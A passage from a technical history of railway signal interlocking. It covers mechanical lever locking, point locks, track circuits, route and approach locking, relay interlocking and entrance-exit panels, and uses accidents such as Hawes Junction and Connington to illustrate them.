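In the five-lever junction, each signal leads to one route. When a signal leads to several routes, the levers it must lock depend on how the points ahead are set. The online demonstration *Animated mechanical locking* shows a real frame in which lever 14 works a disc signal. The lever's entry in the locking table reads in part "14 locks 22.50.(2.29w19R)", where "w" stands for "when". Lever 14 always locks 22 and 50 normal, but it locks 2 and 29 normal only when points 19 are reversed. Without the condition, the frame would refuse movements on lines the train was not going to use.

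The simplest case has three levers, where levers 1 and 3 conflict only when lever 2 is normal. In Calvert's mechanism, a movable piece lies between the dogs for levers 1 and 3 while lever 2 is normal, so pushing one dog pushes the other. Reversing lever 2 moves the piece out of the way, so levers 1 and 3 can move independently.

This lock rules out one of the eight combinations of levers 1, 2 and 3, the one with 1 and 3 reversed and 2 normal. Without it, the signalman could reach that combination by moving any of the three levers last, so the lock has three forms instead of two. With lever 2 normal, reversing lever 1 locks lever 3, and reversing lever 3 locks lever 1. With levers 1 and 3 both reversed, lever 2 cannot return to normal. A tester has to try all three forms. In the discussion of Taylor's paper, V. K. Openshaw suggested the maxim "one lock per lever".

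Designers also made mistakes in conditional locks that the ordinary tests did not find. Cartwright (1955), in *Testing of Mechanical Interlocking*, gives an example in which the table allowed signal 6 to be cleared when either lever 2 or both levers 4 and 5 were reversed. A tester working from the table would pull 4, 5 and 6, try to restore 4 and 5, and find both locked, as they should be. But the signalman could also pull lever 2, which met the condition on its own and freed lever 4. He could then move points 3 with signal 6 still clear. Lever 4 would have stayed locked if the position of lever 5 had determined whether signal 6 required lever 2 or lever 4.

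The metal in this example matches the table exactly, but the table allows a combination that its writer overlooked because he pictured the signalman pulling only the levers needed. Cartwright recommended testing from the track plan instead, by setting up every route and trying every way to undo it, and using the table only as a cross-check. He reported that one 106-lever frame took 18 hours to test from the table and 4 hours from the plan.

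Taylor had advised the opposite a year earlier, because a tester working only from the plan is more likely to overlook a lock. Several engineers who heard Cartwright agreed with Taylor and thought the drawing office should find errors in the table. Testing from the table shows whether the fitter built what the designer specified, while testing from the plan shows whether the specification suits the track. T. Guest had already said in the discussion of Taylor's paper that doing both was desirable.

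### The lever in mid-stroke

The argument so far covers only levers that are fully normal or fully reversed. A lever takes time to travel between the two positions, and the points or signal it works move with it. While lever 5 is moving, the points fit neither the main line nor the branch, and no signal should be clear.

Designers make a moving lever lock everything it locks in either position. Lever 5 locks signals 2 and 4 at stop while it is normal, and signals 1 and 3 while it is reversed. In mid-stroke it has to lock all four, so when the signalman pulls it from normal, it must lock 1 and 3 at the start of its stroke and release 2 and 4 only at the end. Engineers call this first and last motion.

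A frame can fail at either end of a lever's stroke. Saxby and Farmer's advertisement *The New Lever Locking Frame, 1888* quotes a textbook, Barry's *Railway Appliances*, on both failures. If a signal lever locks the points lever too late, the signalman can shift the points while the signal is clearing. If a points lever releases the signal lever too early, he can clear the signal before the points are home. Barry says engineers found both dangers "serious in practice". Reid reports "serious accidents" from levers that released others before they were fully home. Reid and Saxby and Farmer had new frames to sell, and neither identifies a specific accident, but Barry's mechanical argument does not depend on their claims.

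Some early designs did not meet the condition. In Michael Lane's frame of 1865, for the Great Western, each locking plate moved in proportion to its lever. If a signalman pulled two conflicting levers together, neither plate moved far enough to block the other lever until both levers were well into their stroke. Calvert says the result would at best be a jammed frame. Stevens's hook locking, of about 1860, had the opposite fault. It acted only early in the stroke and had no last motion, so it released the next lever too soon. The Great Western introduced a frame with first motion in 1872 and one with both first and last motion in 1890.

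The American frame of Toucey and Buchanan, first installed at Spuyten Duyvil in New York in 1875, had a pedal beside each lever. Stepping on the pedal tilted a plate and released the lever, provided no conflicting lever had locked it. According to Calvert, a concerted attempt to pull two levers at once could defeat the frame. An operator could probably release one lever and move it just enough to keep its plate from dropping back, do the same with a conflicting lever, and then pull both. This would work because neither lever would lock the other until both had left their plates.

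Tappet locking can come close to first and last motion if the blade travels much further than the width of a dog. Moving the blade by half that width is enough to push the dog out of its notch, so if the whole stroke is four times the width, the blade completes the locking in the first eighth of the stroke and begins the release in the last eighth. A signalman can still move a locked lever slightly, and that slack grows with wear.

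Catch locking removes the slack by using the catch to work the locking. A spring catch holds the lever at each end of its stroke by dropping into a notch in a curved plate, the quadrant, and the signalman has to squeeze a handle to lift it before the lever will move. Saxby, in *Locking Apparatus for Switches and Signals*, his US patent of 1880, describes the mechanism, which he had patented in England in 1874. A pin on the catch rod runs in a slotted, curved link beside the lever:

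1. Lifting the catch raises one end of the link, which moves the locking through half its travel. All the conflicting levers are now locked, and the lever has not yet moved.
2. The curve of the slot now has the same centre as the lever's swing, so the pin runs along the slot without moving the link. The locking stays still for the whole stroke.
3. Dropping the catch into the far notch pushes the link through the second half of its travel, and only this releases the next lever.

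If the conflicting levers are in the wrong positions, the locking cannot make its first half-movement, so the signalman cannot lift the catch. Pulling the lever has no effect because it is still in its notch. The locking parts therefore carry only the force of his grip on the handle, not the leverage of a six-foot lever, so makers could build them much smaller and lighter. If he leaves a lever in mid-stroke, every lever that conflicts with either of its end positions stays locked until he finishes the stroke or returns the lever.

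Two conflicting levers can no longer both start moving, because the first catch to rise prevents the second from rising. If the signalman squeezes both handles at the same moment, the parts meet before either lever leaves its notch.

Calvert dates the idea of locking the catch to 1867 and credits it to Easterbrook, a Saxby and Farmer employee who took out his own patent. Saxby held the patent for driving the locking from the catch, and Calvert says neither man could sell a frame combining the two until the patents expired. This is hard to reconcile with Calvert's own description of Saxby and Farmer's 1874 frame, in which the catch drives the locking and a blocked part holds the catch down. The makers later combined the catch with tappets. Reid split each blade into two layers, one moved by the lever and the other by the catch, so that the notches lined up only when the catch was down and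 a dog could not enter any notch in mid-stroke.

US rules still set limits for both kinds of frame. Where the lever drives the locking, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mechanical locking, maintenance requirements* lets a locked lever move no more than three-eighths of an inch along the quadrant. Where the catch drives it, a locked lever's catch must stay at least three-eighths of an inch below the top of the quadrant, so the lever cannot leave its notch. The Code's *Latch shoes, rocker links, and quadrants* (1968) adds that on Saxby and Farmer machines the locking must not release in mid-stroke, even if a man's weight is put on the link.

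### From the lever to the rail

Everything described so far locks levers to other levers, but the rails may be several hundred yards from the signal box, at the end of a long rod. Rods can break, and their length changes with temperature. Calvert calculates that 100 yards of steel grows by 1.7 inches when the temperature rises by 72 degrees Fahrenheit, so a 350-yard rod, the British limit for rod-worked points from 1925, would grow by about six inches. Engineers put reversing cranks in the rod so that one half pushes while the other pulls, and the two expansions cancel.

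A second layer of locking, outside the signal box, checks that the equipment on the ground has followed the lever. The guide *Mechanical locking* states the principle that the signalling system never relies on the lever's position alone.

The first device at facing points is the facing point lock. A bar with two holes ties the two movable rails together. When the points are fully over either way, one of the holes lines up with a bolt, and the signalman pushes the bolt in with a separate lever. If a stone holds the points half an inch open, the bolt hits solid metal and its lever cannot complete its stroke.

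Calvert leaves it to the reader to add this lever, number 6, to the five-lever junction. Signals 1 and 2 send trains through the points in the facing direction, so each needs lever 6 reversed, with the bolt in. Signals 3 and 4 do not need it. When reversed, lever 6 also locks lever 5 in its current position. The frame now allows 10 combinations out of 64. To change from signal 1 to signal 2, the signalman has to restore 1, withdraw the bolt with 6, reverse 5, put the bolt back with 6, and then reverse 2, and no other sequence of five pulls works.

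The lock between 5 and 6 is unlike the others. It allows the bolt to be in with the points either normal or reversed, but stops the points from moving while the bolt is in. It therefore rules out only having the bolt in with the points mid-stroke, a combination that appears only when mid-stroke counts as a position of its own.

The bolt also made it possible to protect a train standing on the points. A long bar beside the rail, called a detector bar or fouling bar, is linked to the bolt so that it must rise to the level of the rail head and fall again whenever the bolt goes in or out. A wheel on the rail stops the bar from rising, so while a train is passing over it the signalman cannot withdraw the bolt or move the points, even if he has already put the signal back to stop. The bar has to be longer than the widest gap between wheels, or it could rise between two of them.

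The bolt does not guard against one fault, a broken rod to the points. If the rod breaks while the points lie for the main line, the signalman can still restore lever 1, withdraw the bolt and pull lever 5, which moves easily because nothing is attached to it. The points do not move, so when he pulls lever 6, the bolt goes back into the hole it has just left. Every lever is now correctly set for the branch, so the frame lets him pull lever 2 while the points still lie for the main line.

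To catch this, the engineer passes the wire for signal 2 through a lock that the points themselves move. Unless the points really are reversed, the wire cannot slide and the signal stays at stop. C. F. Whitworth invented this wire lock in 1853, a year after the staff at East Retford fitted their bar to a point rail and before railways had a frame to use it with. *Mechanical locking* describes an arrangement in which the bolt drives one slide and the ends of the two movable rails drive two more, and the signal can clear only if all three line up. Electrical contacts on the points can do the same job by releasing an electric lock on the signal lever.

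The detector bar is the only one of these devices that a train operates, and it acts only while wheels are over it. The frame therefore still has the same gap as the four-row table. Once an express has passed signal 1, the signalman can restore the signal, withdraw the bolt and move the points before the train reaches the bar.

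## Locking that depends on the train: route locking and approach locking

The detector bar is the only part of a lever frame that responds to a train, so a signalman who forgets where a train is standing can pull levers in a correct order and still cause a collision. This happened on Christmas Eve 1910 at Hawes Junction, a station on the Midland Railway's main line over the Pennines.

Harvey's *The 1910 Hawes Junction Disaster* (2023) draws on the Board of Trade's official report. Alfred Sutton, an experienced signalman near the end of a ten-hour shift, had let two light engines (locomotives without a train) returning to Carlisle on to the northbound main line, where they waited at his last signal. Accounts put the wait at 13 or 20 minutes. He had other trains to deal with and forgot the engines. At 5.43 a.m. he cleared his signals for a northbound express. The drivers of the light engines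 saw the signal in front of them clear, assumed it was for them and set off at about 25 miles an hour. The express, travelling at about 60, soon ran into them from behind, and twelve people died.

No lock between levers could have stopped Sutton. The points lay correctly for the main line, and he had opened no conflicting route. The signals he cleared stood one after another on the same track, and a signalman clears them all for a train that is not stopping. He had also followed the block system, because the line ahead was empty when the next signal box accepted the express. He cleared the signals for the express, but the light engines proceeded on them first.

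The Board of Trade's inspector blamed Sutton because "he took no action to remind himself of the position of the Carlisle engines". He also blamed the engine crews, who, under a rule for trains detained at signals, should have whistled and sent a fireman to the signal box. Some railways gave signalmen collars to slip over a lever as a reminder, but the Midland had not. All these safeguards depended on someone remembering to use them. A device that could prevent the error without anyone's help had existed since the 1870s.

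### The track circuit

A track circuit uses the rails as wires. Engineers divide the line into sections by putting insulation in the rail joints. At one end of a section, a power supply such as a battery feeds a small current into one rail. The current runs to the far end, passes through a relay (an electromagnet that moves electrical contacts) and returns along the other rail. While the section is empty, the current holds the relay up. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. They have less resistance than the relay, so the current flows through them instead and the relay drops.

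The relay's contacts can control anything electrical. If there had been a track circuit at Sutton's last signal, its dropped relay could have kept him from clearing the signals behind the engines.

The important design choice is that current flows when the section is empty. A flat battery, a cut wire or a broken connection stops the current just as a train does, so the relay drops and the section shows as occupied. The fault delays trains but does not endanger them. A bell that rang when a train arrived would stay silent if its battery died, the same defect that Rapier criticised in the warning whistle.

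Some failures are still unsafe. Pachl describes maintenance and inspection vehicles that do not connect the rails reliably, so the relay may stay up with a vehicle in the section. Heavy rust, dirt or sand can have the same effect under an ordinary train. In 1990 a steam train stalled on a gradient near Cowan, in New South Wales, and the sand its crew had used for grip insulated its wheels from the rails. The signal behind it showed clear, and a passenger train ran into it, killing six people.

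Railways deal with these cases by procedure. Under a typical rule that Pachl gives, at least one train a day must run through each section to keep the rails clean. If a day passes without one, the next train must enter slowly enough to stop short of anything its driver can see, unless staff can check the section some other way. Staff must protect a maintenance vehicle by holding the signals at stop. Interlocking was meant to replace prohibitions like these, which apply where the track circuit gives no sign that anything is wrong.

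An axle counter avoids the problem of rust by counting the axles that enter and leave a section, and shows the section clear only if the numbers match. The descriptions below assume track circuits, but the locking works the same way with axle counters.

### The electric lever lock

A mechanical frame needs a part that locks a lever according to the state of a relay. The Ministry of Transport (1969) described one in its report on a derailment at Connington South, near Peterborough. A dog fell by gravity into a notch in a piece fixed to the lever. To free the lever, the signalman pressed a foot switch, which sent current through a coil that lifted the dog. The current could flow only if the track circuit over the points was clear.

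The lock needs current to open but none to stay shut, so, like the track circuit, it fails safe when the current is lost. If the dog stuck partway, the last part of the lever's stroke pulled it down into the notch. Each lock had an emergency release, but the signalman had to break a paper seal to reach it.

At Connington, these locks held the levers for the facing points and their bolt. On 5 March 1967 an express passed over the points at about 75 miles an hour and its rear coaches derailed, killing five people. The ministry's inspector found no significant fault in the signalling, the track or the train, and concluded that the signalman had unlocked and opened the points while the train was passing over them.

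The seals on the emergency releases were intact, so the signalman must have got past the locks some other way. The track circuit that controlled them began 58 feet beyond the signal, which a train at 75 miles an hour covers in about half a second. The signalman had probably put the signal back to stop as the locomotive reached it, too late for the driver to see, and so released the mechanical locking. He then withdrew the bolt and lifted the catch of the points lever before the train reached the track circuit, so the electric lock operated too late to hold the lever. Tests on a similar frame showed that an experienced signalman could just do this in under two seconds.

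Each lock had worked as designed. The mechanical locking held the points while the signal was clear, and the electric locks held them while the train was on the track circuit, but the points were unlocked for a second or so in between.

### One train through the junction

Route locking removes part of that gap. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines it (under *Locking, route*) as electric locking that takes effect when a train passes a clear signal and prevents the movement of any points ahead of the train in the route it has entered. It therefore covers points that the train has not yet reached, whereas a lock worked only by the track circuit over one set of points holds them only once a wheel is on that circuit.

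Take the junction from the previous section. Signal 1 admits a train from the single track to the main line, lever 5 works the points, and lever 6 bolts them. Section A runs from the signal to just short of the points, section B covers the points, and section C is the main line beyond. A train passes through in five steps:

1. **Lock.** The signalman sets lever 5 normal and reverses lever 6 to put the bolt in. Pulling lever 1 will lock both, along with the levers for the other signals.
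2. **Prove.** Electrical contacts show that the points have reached the normal position and that the bolt is in. The track relays show that A, B and C are empty. If any of these conditions fails, the signal stays at stop.
3. **Clear.** Signal 1 clears. If a section ahead shows as occupied while the signal is clear, the signal returns to stop.
4. **Occupy.** The train enters A. The relay for A drops and returns signal 1 to stop, so no second train can follow on the same permission. Route locking now holds the points, even if the signalman puts lever 1 back.
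5. **Release.** The train moves from A to B and from B to C. When its last axle has left B, the points are free.

Step 2 would have prevented the collision at Hawes Junction. Step 4 probably would have too, because the light engines would have put the last signal back to stop behind them, a minute or more before the express arrived.

Pachl distinguishes complete release, which requires the train to have cleared all the points and occupied the track it is going to, from sectional release, which frees each section behind the train. The choice makes little difference at a junction with one set of points, but at the entrance to a large station, a route may run through many sets, with other trains waiting to use the first. If the points extend over 400 metres and the train is moving at 10 metres a second, sectional release can free the first set 40 seconds earlier. The US definition allows sectional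 release but does not require it.

Locking that depends on the train requires the track to be divided finely enough. *Hawes Junction 1910*, a post by pilotman (2012) on a signalling simulation forum, describes the track circuits that the Midland fitted after the accident as very basic. They often ran from one signal to the next, across all the points between them, so they could not lock the points. If the post is right, the Midland had protected standing trains from a signalman's forgetfulness but had not made the locking of its points depend on the train.

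Sections can also be too short. Suppose section B is 12 metres long and a carriage has 15 metres between its front and rear sets of wheels. For 3 metres of travel, no wheel touches the rails of section B, although the carriage is above the points. The relay picks up, and the points could move between the two sets of wheels. Pachl therefore requires any section that releases separately to be longer than the greatest distance between adjacent axles in a train. Makers of detector bars had followed the same rule.

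Sequence locking prevents a section from releasing before the one behind it has released. Suppose a train is on both A and B, and dirt briefly breaks the contact between its wheels and the rails on B. The relay for B picks up as if the train had left. This would free the points, but sequence locking keeps them locked because A has not released.

Sequence locking no longer protects the train once its tail has left A. If the last vehicle then loses contact while it is on the points, the sections have cleared in the correct order and the points release under it. Designers can reduce this danger by making the relay stay up for a few seconds before anything releases. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* (2023) has a separate standard for this "loss of shunt" at interlockings, "shunt" being the engineers'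 word for the connection the wheels make.

### Cancelling a signal the driver has already seen

Route locking starts only when the train passes the signal. If the signalman puts signal 1 back to stop while an express is still approaching, the locking described so far lets him withdraw the bolt and move the points at once.

When a signal changes to stop in front of a train, the driver may be unable to stop in time. In 1950 the Irish Mail was approaching Penmaenmawr, in Wales, at 60 to 70 miles an hour. It had passed its distant signal at clear, but the signalman put the home signal to stop just before the engine reached it. According to the Ministry of Transport report on the accident, the driver braked fully but still hit a light engine 547 yards beyond the signal at 45 to 50 miles an hour. The midpoints of those speed ranges give an average deceleration of only about 0.4 metres per second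 squared.

Now take a train at 40 metres a second (144 km/h) that brakes at a steady 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs 40/0.5 = 80 seconds to stop, and it covers 40²/(2 × 0.5) = 1,600 metres in that time. If the driver starts to brake at distance *x* from the signal and *x* is less than 1,600 metres, he passes it at a speed of √(40² − 2 × 0.5 × *x*):

| Distance from the signal when braking starts | Speed at the signal | Time to reach it | Distance run beyond it |
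|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 m | 0 | 80 s | 0 |
| 1,500 m | 10 m/s | 60 s | 100 m |
| 1,200 m | 20 m/s | 40 s | 400 m |
| 700 m | 30 m/s | 20 s | 900 m |

In every row, the train has either stopped at the signal or passed it within 80 seconds. If it has stopped, the points are safe to move, and if it has passed, it is in section A and route locking holds the points. The points must therefore stay locked for at least 80 seconds after the signal goes back to stop.

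Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' definition, *Locking, approach*, approach locking applies while a train is within a specified distance of a clear signal. If the signal then returns to stop, no points in the route may move, and no conflicting signal may clear, until a set time has passed. *Quick Release of Approach Locking* (Greaves, 2005), a design proposal for railways in New South Wales, allows release when the train has had enough time to stop or the interlocking has proof that the train is no longer approaching.

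The delay is commonly two minutes, as in Greaves's system. In a report on an accident at Lenton in 1971, Britain's Department of the Environment described an automatic two-minute timer in the area worked from Trent signal box. While the timer ran, the route stayed locked and the signalman could not set up a conflicting one. The department said the delay was there in case a train was already too close to stop.

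For the express in the table, two minutes leaves 40 seconds to spare, but a slow train in fog can need more than two minutes. Suppose a goods train passes the distant signal, 1,600 metres out, at 12 metres a second, and the signalman puts both signals back immediately afterwards. The driver has seen a clear distant signal, so he keeps his speed until he sees the stop signal, which in fog may be only 100 metres away. He reaches that point after 125 seconds, when the timer has run out. He needs 144 metres to stop, so he passes the signal at 6.6 metres a second. In clear weather he would have seen the signal in time. A timer based only on the fastest train's braking time may therefore be too short, and the designer also has to allow for the time a slower train takes to come within sight of the signal.

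A similar timer protects the far end of a route. Many railways lock a stretch of track, called the overlap, beyond the signal where the train is due to stop, in case it overruns. Pachl describes points in the overlap that release a set time after the train enters the last section before the signal, by which time it should have stopped.

### What the delay costs

A simpler arrangement, called time locking, starts the timer whenever the signalman cancels a clear signal, whether or not a train is near. It needs no track circuits on the approach, so a fault in one cannot defeat it. The Code of Federal Regulations requires either approach or time locking at all controlled signals where a route or the direction of traffic can change.

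Time locking delays each cancellation by two minutes, even if the nearest train is 30 kilometres away. Approach locking adds no delay when no train is near, but the railway has to define "near". If the distant signal stands 1,600 metres before the stop signal and a driver can see it from 400 metres away, the approach zone must begin at least 2,000 metres before the stop signal. Pachl gives about 2 kilometres as the limit for one track circuit, so on a fast line each signal needs at least one more circuit, and usually several.

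The advantage of approach locking over time locking depends on the traffic. With one train every five minutes at 40 metres a second, a 2,000-metre zone is occupied for 50 seconds out of every 300. If cancellations come at random, five out of six would take effect at once. With a train every two minutes at 20 metres a second, the same zone is occupied for 100 seconds out of every 120. Approach locking then causes almost as much delay as time locking, and each two-minute wait is as long as the interval between trains.

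Greaves found that the timer was also delaying trains after normal movements. These are far more common than cancellations, so they account for more of the delay. When signals stood close together, a second train could already be on the approach when the first passed its signal. The interlocking in use had no quick way to establish that the first had gone, so the second kept the route locked until the 120 seconds ran out. Greaves says this had a major impact at junctions. The same happened when a locomotive left its wagons on the approach and drew forward past the signal.

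Pachl also mentions a special command that cancels a route without the delay. The system records its use automatically, and the signalman has to judge for himself that no train is too close.

### Proving that the train has gone by

Greaves's remedy was to let the train release the approach locking by passing the signal. An occupied reading from section A, just beyond the signal, is not enough to show that the train has passed, because a track circuit also shows as occupied when it fails. That failure is safe when "occupied" keeps a signal at stop, but dangerous when it unlocks points. If the circuit for A failed while a train was approaching, the signal would go to stop in front of the driver, who would begin to brake. If an occupied reading from A were enough to release the locking, the same fault would also free the points ahead of the train.

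A single change in one circuit is therefore not enough. A train leaves a more distinctive pattern, because it occupies A alone, then A and B together, then B alone. Greaves compared three circuits that check for this pattern with increasing strictness. The table shows what each would do if a fault imitated a train while the real one was still approaching:

| Fault while a train approaches | A occupied at some time, then B alone | A alone at some time, then B alone | A alone, then both, then B alone, without a break |
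|---|---|---|---|
| B fails, then A drops out and recovers | points free | points locked | points locked |
| A drops out and recovers, then B fails | points free | points free | points locked |
| A fails, then B fails, then A recovers | points free | points free | points free |

Greaves chose the strictest circuit because it added little complexity. In an ordinary movement, all three circuits release the route when the train's tail leaves A. If the train stops with its tail still on A and another train is approaching, none of them can release the route early, so the 120 seconds still apply.

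No check of two track circuits can exclude the last row, because the fault produces the same sequence as a train. Greaves argued that this fault was unlikely. A blown fuse or a broken wire changes a circuit once and leaves it in that state, and he found no combination of such failures that would release the locking unsafely. For that to happen, the circuits would have to be unstable. He added that the signal could not have cleared unless both circuits had just been working, and that equipment that has just been shown to work seldom fails within the next few minutes without some outside cause.

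The weakness of this argument is that the approaching train can be the outside cause. Greaves notes that on an electrified line, a failed insulated joint could expose both circuits to surges in the traction current from trains braking or accelerating several hundred metres away. A driver who sees his signal go to stop will brake, so the surge could come when the locking is most needed.

An older New South Wales arrangement used a third circuit, on the approach to the signal, which had to show as occupied and then clear. Greaves says this made release by a single fault practically impossible. But the arrangement also stopped the route from releasing when a second train followed closely, the delay he wanted to remove. He rejected requiring only that the approach circuit show as occupied, because a waiting train would satisfy that condition, and other faults might then release the points only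 when a train was at the signal.

### Rules that depend on history and time

Route and approach locking add the train that the four-row table in the first section left out. One route through the junction now has five states:

| State | Signal | Points | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | stop | will move | signalman sets the route: *set* |
| Set, no train near | clear | locked | signalman cancels: *free* at once; a train comes near: *set, train near* |
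| Set, train near | clear | locked | signalman cancels: *timing*; train passes the signal: *occupied* |
| Timing | stop | locked | 120 seconds pass: *free*; train passes the signal: *occupied* |
| Occupied | stop | locked | train clears the points: *free* |

In both the *free* and *timing* states, the signal lever is normal, the signal is at stop, and a train may be on the approach. A signalman could not tell the two states apart from the levers and track circuits, but the points will move only in *free*. The difference is whether he cancelled a clear signal in the last 120 seconds. The system is still a state machine, but its state now includes a running timer and a relay that records past events. As with sequential locking, a list of forbidden lever combinations cannot express this rule.

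Without the timer, *timing* could last for ever. A train that had stopped correctly at the signal would keep the approach circuit occupied, and the points would stay locked until it moved, which it could not do until the signal cleared. The signalman could not give the junction to anyone else. The timer ends this deadlock but weakens the proof. The points should never move while a train that can't stop is approaching them, but the interlocking measures neither speed nor braking, and a standing train affects a track circuit exactly as a fast one does. The interlocking uses elapsed time in place of evidence that the train has stopped, much as a software lease uses it in place of evidence that its holder has finished. An engineer can prove from the table that the points stay locked for 120 seconds, but whether that is long enough depends on the trains, the gradient and the weather.

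## From single levers to whole-route requests: power frames and relays

Track circuits and timers brought relays into the signal box, but mechanical locking still held the levers against one another. Over the following decades, relays replaced the mechanical locking, and signalmen began to request a whole route instead of moving its parts one at a time. Some railways made only one of these changes.

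### When the lever became a switch

By the 1890s some British frames were so large that working them took a lot of walking and hauling. According to Nock's *Power Interlockings* (1956), railways first turned to power to reduce that labour. On 15 January 1899 the Great Eastern Railway opened the first British power interlocking at Granary Junction, which led into the Bishopsgate goods station in London. Electrically controlled compressed air moved 25 signals and 43 sets of points. With hand-worked levers, the layout would have needed two signal boxes. The United States already had 49 installations of the same system.

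A power lever is only a switch, so its position shows what the signalman has commanded and nothing about the points. They could stick halfway while the lever completed its stroke and released the signal. Indication locking prevents this. US rules, in eCFR's *Part 236* (1968), define it as electric locking that stops unsafe lever movements when a signal or set of points has failed to follow its own lever. A power frame of 1906 at Girard Junction, near Erie in Pennsylvania, worked like this, according to *New York Central Installs First Button-Control Route Interlocking*, a trade-journal article of 1937:

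1. The operator moved the lever part of the way, which started the motor at the points.
2. The motor moved the points and locked them.
3. A lock on the lever then released, and the operator completed the stroke.

Each lever took four to six seconds. The last part of its stroke, which frees the next lever, now had to wait until the points had finished moving.

The locks between levers stayed mechanical. Connor, in *London Underground Signalling*, describes a frame with miniature levers. Each lever turned a shaft that slid a horizontal bar, and dogs on the bar pushed upright pieces up or down, which blocked the bars of conflicting levers. Engineers had long known that circuits could do the locking instead. In the discussion of Nock's paper, T. S. Lascelles said they were cautious partly because they feared that signalmen would mistake a correct refusal for a failure and do something rash. A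 signalman can feel that a lever is locked, but if he turns a switch and nothing happens, he may decide that the equipment is broken. Lascelles also said that signal departments had wanted machinery their own fitters could maintain, without calling in the telegraph department, which looked after anything electrical.

The steel locking became unmanageable in the 1920s. The Southern Railway's frame at London Bridge, installed in 1928, had 311 levers and weighed 23 tons. Fitters had to align the locking bars precisely so that the small levers could slide them, and Nock says that altering the locking of such a frame was much harder than designing it.

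### How a circuit expresses "clear only if"

As *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) explains, a relay's normally open contacts close only while current flows through its magnet, and its normally closed contacts open only then. To control signal 1 at the junction in the first section, an engineer can run the current for a signal relay through a series of contacts, each closed only while one condition holds:

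- the signalman is calling for signal 1 to clear;
- detection shows the points normal;
- the track sections ahead are empty;
- signal 2 is at stop.

The signal is clear only while current holds up the signal relay, and current reaches that relay only if every contact is closed. If any condition fails, its contact opens and the signal returns to stop.

Contacts in series mean "and", and contacts side by side mean "or". The third section described two signal levers, 1 and 3, that conflict only while points lever 2 is normal. The circuit for signal 1 needs one contact that closes when signal 3 is at stop and, beside it, another that closes when points 2 are reversed. This takes less ingenuity than the movable piece of steel, but it covers only one of the lock's three forms. Signal 3 needs its own pair of contacts, and so do points 2, to stop them from returning to normal while both signals are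 clear. The piece of steel enforces all three forms at once, but a circuit designer has to provide each one separately and can forget one.

A broken wire must have the same effect as a train, as it does in a track circuit. If the signal's current passes through a normally open contact of the track relay, a train or a broken wire opens the contact and sets the signal to stop. The eCFR requires control circuits that affect safety to follow this closed circuit principle, under which interrupting the current must put the equipment in its most restrictive condition.

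The principle relies on the relay dropping when its current stops. The relays the New York Central fitted at Girard in 1937 had springs to press their contacts together, but the moving part was heavy enough to fall without them. Stray current could hold a relay up when it should drop. The same US rules require railways to keep safety circuits free of any leak to earth that carries 75 per cent or more of the current needed to hold a device in its permissive state.

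### Taking the lock off the lever

In 1929 the Southern Railway opened a frame with no mechanical locking at North Kent East Junction. Each lever had an electromagnetic lock, which released only when current reached it through contacts on the other levers. The signalman noticed no difference, since a locked lever still would not move. Engineers could now alter the locking by changing wires and no longer had to put all the levers in one row.

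A. E. Tattersall, of the London and North Eastern Railway, then removed the lock from the lever. At Goole, and on a larger scale at Thirsk in 1933, he replaced levers with thumb switches that could always be turned. If the interlocking did not allow the movement, the relays did not respond, so turning the switch was harmless. Nock says that many signal engineers and operating men openly criticised the idea, and Barnes (1953), in *Liverpool Street Resignalling*, recalls that conservative colleagues mocked it. Barnes thought the change was modest, because the relays locked the points and signals instead of the levers that controlled them.

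The London Underground compromised in several signal boxes of the 1930s, where relays did all the safety locking but the levers kept mechanical locks between them. Connor says these locks served to remind a signalman who tried to set up a conflicting movement.

The fear of a misread refusal was reasonable, and railways still need a procedure for it. According to Pachl, when a signal does not clear, the operator must find out why before bypassing anything. If the interlocking rejected the route, perhaps because another train is still using part of it, the operator has to wait. If it accepted the route but failed to complete it, perhaps because some points have not reached their position, the operator has to secure the route by other means. The block system may also be holding the signal, and all three cases look the same to the driver.

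Relay interlocking had a good early safety record. At the meeting that discussed Nock's paper, Colonel Wilson, a government inspector, said that Thirsk had run for 23 years without a dangerous failure. Points had moved under a train there two years before the meeting, but he said that the official report had found no connection with the interlocking.

### Asking for a whole route

Power frames made levers easier to pull but did not greatly reduce their number. In 1908, the frame at Glasgow Central had 338 working levers for 365 signals and sets of points. Critics argued that the number of men a busy signal box needed depended more on the number of lever movements than on the effort each one took.

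French railways already had levers that set a complete route. An early British treatise, which Nock quotes without naming, called them "a very costly fad". Railways eventually tried all four combinations of locking and control:

| | One control for each signal or set of points | One control for a whole route |
|---|---|---|
| Steel locks the levers | Granary Junction, 1899 | Winchester, 1922 |
| Relays lock the points and signals | Leeds City, 1930s | Thirsk, 1933 |

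At Thirsk a single switch could set 14 pairs of points and clear a signal in six seconds. With one lever for each piece of equipment, the layout would have needed a frame of 170 levers.

A panel with a separate control for each route needs many controls, because one signal may lead to several routes. At Girard Junction, ten signals controlled 40 routes. An entrance-exit panel needs fewer controls because the operator selects a route by its two ends. The first went into service at Brunswick, in Liverpool, on 28 February 1937. According to the Science Museum Group's *Brunswick Route Setting Panel*, the method came to dominate Britain's railways in the second half of the century. Girard Junction got its panel in September 1937, with ten entrance knobs and ten exit buttons on a track diagram.

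On the old Girard frame, a route from one of the main tracks to a siding on the branch took six levers and about 30 seconds. On the panel, the operator turned the entrance knob, pushed the exit button and waited about nine seconds while the relays did the following:

1. Turning the knob energised relays for every route that could start there.
2. Pushing the button selected one of them, provided no conflicting route was set.
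3. The points moved, almost simultaneously.
4. When the points agreed with the route, the signal cleared.

The interlocking had always determined which sequences were safe, but on a lever frame the operator had to find one and carry it out. Pachl calls this older principle cascade locking, in which pulling each lever releases the next. On the panel the operator makes one request, which the machine either refuses or carries out. The machine doesn't have to store a sequence, because the signal's circuit stays open until the points are in position. The order in which the points move relative to one another doesn't matter for safety. At Girard the relays started them at slightly different times only to limit the surge of current.

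Setting a route can also fail partway. If snow blocks one set of points, the others move, the signal stays at stop, and a lamp on the panel shows which set has failed. Girard's panel had a separate key for each set, so the operator could throw the points back and forth to crush the snow. These keys had no effect while a route was set over the points, so they gave finer control without bypassing the interlocking. Thirsk had 35 individual switches for unusual movements.

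A system can also hold a request instead of refusing it or carrying it out immediately. From 1934, a signalman using the Underground's route levers at West Kensington could request a conflicting route while a train was still on the previous one. The relays kept the new signal at stop until the train had cleared the relevant track circuits. This let signalmen work ahead, but each stored request took effect later without another decision.

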